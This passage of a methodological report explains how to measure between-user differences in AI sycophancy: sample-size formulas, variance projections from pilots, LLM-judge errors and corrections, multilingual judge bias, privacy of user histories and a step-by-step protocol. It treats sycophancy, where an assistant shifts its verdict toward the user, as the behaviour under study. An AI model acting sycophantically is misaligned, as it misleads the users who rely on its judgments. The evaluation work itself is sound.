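R* = √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

In their study of programming problems, c_p is the cost of obtaining one problem and c_g is the cost of generating one answer. σ_b² is the variance in success rates between problems, and μ_w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to chance in a single attempt at a problem with success rate p. For a test of users, c_p becomes the cost of recruiting a user, c_g the cost of running and grading a conversation, and σ_b² the variance between users.

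The ratio μ_w/σ_b² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 19 when ρ is 0.05. If a user costs $20 and a conversation costs 20 cents, R* is √(19 × 100), or about 44 conversations per user. Any number from 20 to 100 gives a standard error within 8% of the smallest possible.

Repeats help far less on programming problems. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because most problems either always pass or always fail. By contrast, when ρ is 0.05, the result of a single conversation depends mostly on chance, so repetition can reduce the variance up to 20-fold.

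The formula minimizes the error in the average rate. An evaluator who cares more about finding a small, badly served group should recruit more users than the formula gives.

### What a pilot study can project

The formula requires variances that nobody knows in advance, so the evaluator has to estimate them from a pilot. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes how to do this when an LLM judge grades the answers. The evaluator estimates each variance component from a small crossed test, then divides it by the number of users, prompts, judges or runs in a proposed design. A simplified version for a test of user contexts is

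variance of the average = σ²(user)/N + σ²(prompt)/K + σ²(judge)/G + σ²(user × prompt)/(NK) + σ²(luck)/(NKR)

with N user contexts, K prompts, G judges and R runs of each combination. Suppose a pilot with several judges gives 0.006 for users, 0.020 for prompts, 0.001 for judges, 0.010 for the interaction and 0.123 for luck. With 20 user contexts, the projections are:

| Prompts | Runs | Judges | Answers | Projected standard error |
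|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 600 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 1,200 | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 4.9 points |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 800 | 3.6 points |

Doubling the runs barely reduces the error here, because chance was already a small part of it. Messing found a similar pattern in a safety test where three LLM judges graded 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and judges' disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding eight repeated runs and two more wordings would cut it by a further 5% at 120 times the cost.

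A larger study can be more misleading if its uncertainty calculation leaves out the judge. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing compared intervals from one judge and one prompt with the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed them around one judge's results. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

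The last design in the table has only one run per combination, which is efficient but works only because the pilot has already measured luck. As Anand (2026) notes in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, noise can't be estimated from a single-run design because luck can't be separated from an interaction. Anand therefore had nine judges grade everything three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical because the software had saved the first response and returned it again. Someone who hadn't checked the response identifiers would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

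Zhou and colleagues recommend pilots with two or three runs, which estimated ρ with an average error of about 0.1 in their data. That error is acceptable for programming problems, where ρ is around 0.75, but too large to be useful for sycophancy if ρ is 0.05. A pilot with 20 user contexts, ten prompts and three runs would give a standard error of about 0.03, if the interaction between contexts and prompts is small.

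### How a judge's mistakes hide real differences

Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and repeated grading reduces their effect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's own majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on clearer cases would probably be steadier.

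But a judge can also make the same mistake every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* had seven open models check whether answers to reasoning problems matched a reference, rating every item ten times. On the main set of items, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all the tests, treating the ratings as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times too small. These models were small (at most 32 billion parameters) and were not grading sycophancy, but an unclear rubric could easily produce the same kind of repeated mistake.

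If the judge is equally accurate for all users, its mistakes make users look more alike than they are. Sensitivity is the share of sycophantic answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly passes. Their sum minus one is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. A user's expected rate of flagged answers is

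flagged rate = J × underlying rate + (1 − specificity)

Differences between users are therefore multiplied by J, and the between-user variance is multiplied by J². With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, J is 0.75, and a true ρ of 0.05 looks like 0.028. In the design with 40 users and ten conversations each, power falls from 55% to about 30%.

Real sycophancy judges can be worse. The one in *PersistBench* matched human labels on 39 of 50 answers. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught 25 of 31 sycophantic answers and correctly passed 14 of the other 19, for a J of about 0.54. If users' true average rate were 20% and ρ were 0.05, that judge would report an average of 37% and a ρ of about 0.01. These numbers are rough because the specificity comes from only 19 answers. The judge in *SyPS* did better, matching human labels 86.4% of the time, but the comparison left out answers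 that people found unclear.

### How a judge creates false differences

A judge may be less accurate for some users than for others. Suppose the judge's specificity is 80% in Ana's language and 95% in English, which Ben uses. Its sensitivity is 80% in both languages, and each user has an underlying rate of 20%. The judge will flag 32% of Ana's answers and 20% of Ben's. Collecting more conversations won't remove this false difference and will make it look more certain.

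The same is true of more prompts and more runs. Anand shows that using only one judge limits how reliably AI systems can be ranked, just as having few scaffolds limited the rankings of AI agents. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. With one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach the conventional reliability standard of 0.8.

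LLM judges are probably less accurate in some languages than in others. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an LLM judge's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of ten languages. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a study in which judges agreed with people much less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) finds that when the judge Jev's verdict in another language differs from its English verdict, the change is usually a new mistake, most often accepting a wrong answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that the consistency of judges' verdicts depends heavily on the answer's form and style as well as its language.

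### Correcting the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Ana's language, this gives (0.32 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 20%, the true rate. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labeled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% and flags 30% of answers. The evaluator would need about 200 human labels there to get a 95% interval less than ten points wide, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number of answers.

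Labeling only English answers and using the same correction for everyone would save money, but it would widen the false gap from 12 points to 16, because Ana's corrected rate with the English specificity would be (0.32 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 36%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in one judge's raw verdicts and 33 points less accurate after a correction shared between the models. The judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between users. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each group and weakening the conclusion if the values differ.

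Another correction is prediction-powered inference, in which the evaluator takes the judge's average over all answers and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a randomly chosen subset. If people's rate on that subset is 12 points below the judge's, the estimate for Ana's language falls from 32% to 20%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, this version got the direction right with human labels for each model, but it estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

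Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels per group, chosen at random, and a separate set of answers for tuning the judge's instructions. Thirty is a bare minimum because, with a judge that has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way when the true rate is 20%. Two hundred labels would reduce that to about four points.

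Arawjo also warns that a judge's high agreement with people does not justify skipping the correction. In one simulation, the judge and human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, yet tests on the judge's raw verdicts gave false alarms about 37% of the time instead of 5%. A small bias toward one group hardly affects overall agreement, but with enough data it makes the groups look clearly different.

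Labels on some answers do not make the judge's verdicts on other answers more accurate. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, labeling 10% of items typically reduced the average error in the estimated overall rate from 12 points to about 3, though the labeled sample was more representative than a random one. The labels didn't improve the ranking of individual items. An evaluator can therefore use a few hundred labels to correct the rate for a language, but still can't be sure about one user whose answers nobody has labeled.

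### What extra judges add

Adding a different judge usually helps more than asking the same one again, but different judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models provided as much information as 3.51 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided as much as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole test.

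LLM judges can also miss sycophancy when they agree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two LLM judges to grade AI tutors. Human reviewers checked all 530 cases where the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520. They also checked 100 cases where the judges agreed and found sycophancy in ten that both judges had passed. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed those ten.

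The grading method can matter more than the number of judges. With 30 questions, the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to three when Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. One judge was enough when asked which of two answers was better, but this method introduced another bias: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator who compares answers in pairs should therefore run every pair in both orders.

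### Using private conversations

Real user contexts give the most realistic results, but they can contain health problems, family quarrels and other people's secrets. The safest source is people who have agreed to the test, as in the study by Jain and colleagues. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people with the most sensitive histories are probably the least likely to take part. A company can reduce the privacy risk by running the test inside its own systems and giving outside researchers only the results.

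The evaluator can remove names and places, or replace the full history with a short memory profile, but either change may alter the assistant's behavior. Testing the assistant with both the original and altered histories of a few consenting users would show how much. The judge can usually work from only the question, the answer and a statement of the belief being tested, which also keeps the rest of the person's history from affecting its judgment.

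Testing on invented users avoids most privacy problems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* built its test from PersonaMem-v2, an existing set of invented personas. Invented personas can't show how widely real users differ, so a reasonable compromise is to develop the test on them and run the final version on a smaller number of real users.

Privacy need not prevent researchers from publishing the main result, the between-user variance, because it is an aggregate. Publishing individual rates is riskier in a small study, because a participant's friends might recognize an unusual record.

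### A protocol for sycophancy

The following plan tests whether stored user contexts, as opposed to users' own wording, cause different rates of sycophancy.

1. Choose the target and the smallest difference that would matter, and write down the analysis before collecting data.
2. Define sycophancy so that agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asks the model five times, in different wordings, to judge the same opinion or action as if it were someone else's. An answer is sycophantic if it shifts from the majority verdict toward the user.
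3. Run a pilot with about 20 user contexts, ten prompts, three runs and three judges. Use it to estimate the variance components and find unclear parts of the rubric. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, people agreed much less about whether the user had given a cue for agreement than about whether the answer had become worse.
4. Choose the full design from the pilot's projections. With variances like those in the earlier example, 100 contexts, 20 prompts and two runs would detect a ρ of 0.01 about 80% of the time, using 4,000 answers. This assumes a perfect judge, so a real test needs more.
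5. Run the combinations as in any replay test, including an empty context, and add an impersonal conversation of typical length. Record the model version and response identifiers.
6. Have judges from at least two companies grade every answer without knowing which context produced it. Have people label a random sample that includes at least 30 answers from each language or other group in the comparison, and about 200 if differences of ten points matter. Two people should label each answer independently.
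7. Fit a random-effects model with terms for user, prompt and their interaction, and correct each group's rate with that group's own labels. If J is similar for everyone, dividing the observed between-user variance by J² corrects it too.
8. Rerun the contexts with the highest estimated rates, and use only the new runs to decide whether those rates are really high.

The published results should let a reader check both the size of the differences and the quality of the grading:

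| Figure | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Average rate | Corrected and uncorrected, and whether it describes these users or a wider population |
| Between-user variance and ρ | The scale used and the number of users, with the upper limit if the estimate is near zero |
| Other variance components | Prompts, user-by-prompt interaction, judges and repeated runs |
| Share of users above the harmful rate | The threshold, the assumed distribution and the result with a different distribution |
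| Judge accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, with the number of human labels |
| Human agreement | How often two people gave the same label |
| Power | The smallest ρ that the test would detect 80% of the time |

Each estimate needs a labeled 95% interval. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* explains that error bars of one standard error have only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, though many readers assume they almost certainly contain it. For the between-user variance, the interval should come from resampling whole users, not single conversations.
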